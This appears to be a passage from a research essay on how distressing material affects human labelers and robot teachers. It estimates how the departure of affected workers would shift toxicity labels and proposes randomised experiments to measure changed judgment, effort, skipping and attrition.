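Developers rarely publish how often labelers skip distressing items. But *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) reports that its labelers could skip a news article and its comments for personal reasons, and nobody did. They may have found the material bearable, or felt they ought to finish. This one project isn't enough to tell how people would behave with worse material.

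Skipping is even harder to see in red-teaming. Anthropic's red-teamers could choose their topics, so avoiding a subject left no record of a skipped item. About 50 people made most of the attacks, so the data could also change considerably if a few of them left.

Kumar's figures allow a rough estimate of how ordinary labeling would change if the most affected people left. About 29% of participants had been targets. If they rate 39% of comments toxic and everyone else rates 30% toxic, the overall share is 32.6%. It falls to 31.5% if half the former targets leave, and to 30% if they all do.

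This average effect is small, which suggests that task designers who fear warnings will ruin their data may be worrying too much. The loss could matter much more for comments about a particular group if members of that group notice insults that others miss. The estimate also assumes that the people who leave are typical of former targets, but they may be the most sensitive.

| Effect on labels | Best available evidence | What remains unmeasured |
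|---|---|---|
| Changed judgment | Short-term changes in experiments by Munzert and colleagues and Lin and colleagues | Effect of distress during weeks of labeling |
| Less effort | Reports from seven labelers of toxic text, and signs of fatigue on harmless text | Hours and care on harmful compared with harmless text |
| Skipped items | One project with no skips for personal reasons | Skipping of severe material, and the labels those items would have had |
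| Loss of the most affected workers | Differences in ratings between people with different pasts | How the labels of people who leave differ from those of people who stay |

### An experiment for labelers

A company with both harmful and harmless text projects could measure all four effects in one experiment. It would recruit people willing to do either kind of work and randomly assign each person to one kind for four weeks. Both groups would have the same pay, hours and right to skip. Everyone would label a set of mild test comments before starting. The company would then hide more mild test comments, including some repeats, in each week's work.

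1. To measure changed judgment, researchers would compare how the two groups' test labels changed.
2. To measure effort, they would compare hours worked, time per test comment and consistency on the repeats.
3. To measure skipping, they would count skipped items and ask a small, well-supported group of volunteers to label a sample of them.
4. To measure the loss of affected workers, they would compare the first test labels of those who left with those of people who stayed. They would also pay leavers to complete a final test.

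Weekly distress ratings would help explain any change in judgment. If labels shifted equally among upset and calm workers, familiarity or comparison with worse material would be more likely causes than distress.

The experiment wouldn't need a very large sample. If labelers' rates of marking comments toxic have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and their before and after rates have a correlation of 0.7, about 72 people would need to finish in each group to give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Randomised exposure is also an established method. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* lists 22 randomised experiments among 55 studies of exposure to hateful content.

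### An experiment for robot teachers

For robots, researchers could reuse the scripted arm from the study by Wang and colleagues. One group would supervise it from within reach, a second from the same distance behind a clear screen, and a third by video from another room. All three would use the same hand controller, because the second and third groups couldn't push the arm directly. The first two groups would have nearly the same view, so a difference between them would probably come from danger. A difference between the second and third could come from the view or the distance.

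The arm only has to seem dangerous. In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), 21 people watched a four-legged robot walk and drop a screwdriver, then answered questions such as how severely it might have injured them. The robot avoided obstacles and stopped on a timer to keep them safe. The arm could similarly carry a soft tool that looks sharp, while a fixed safety layer kept its speed and force within the contact limits.

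Researchers would record when people took over, what they did next, and whether they said they had intervened for the task or for their own safety. They would then train a separate policy on each group's feedback and test all three policies with nobody nearby. If the policy trained by the group within the robot's reach took longer or worse paths than the policy trained by the group behind the screen, the gap would measure how much the teachers' caution had worsened the robot's performance.
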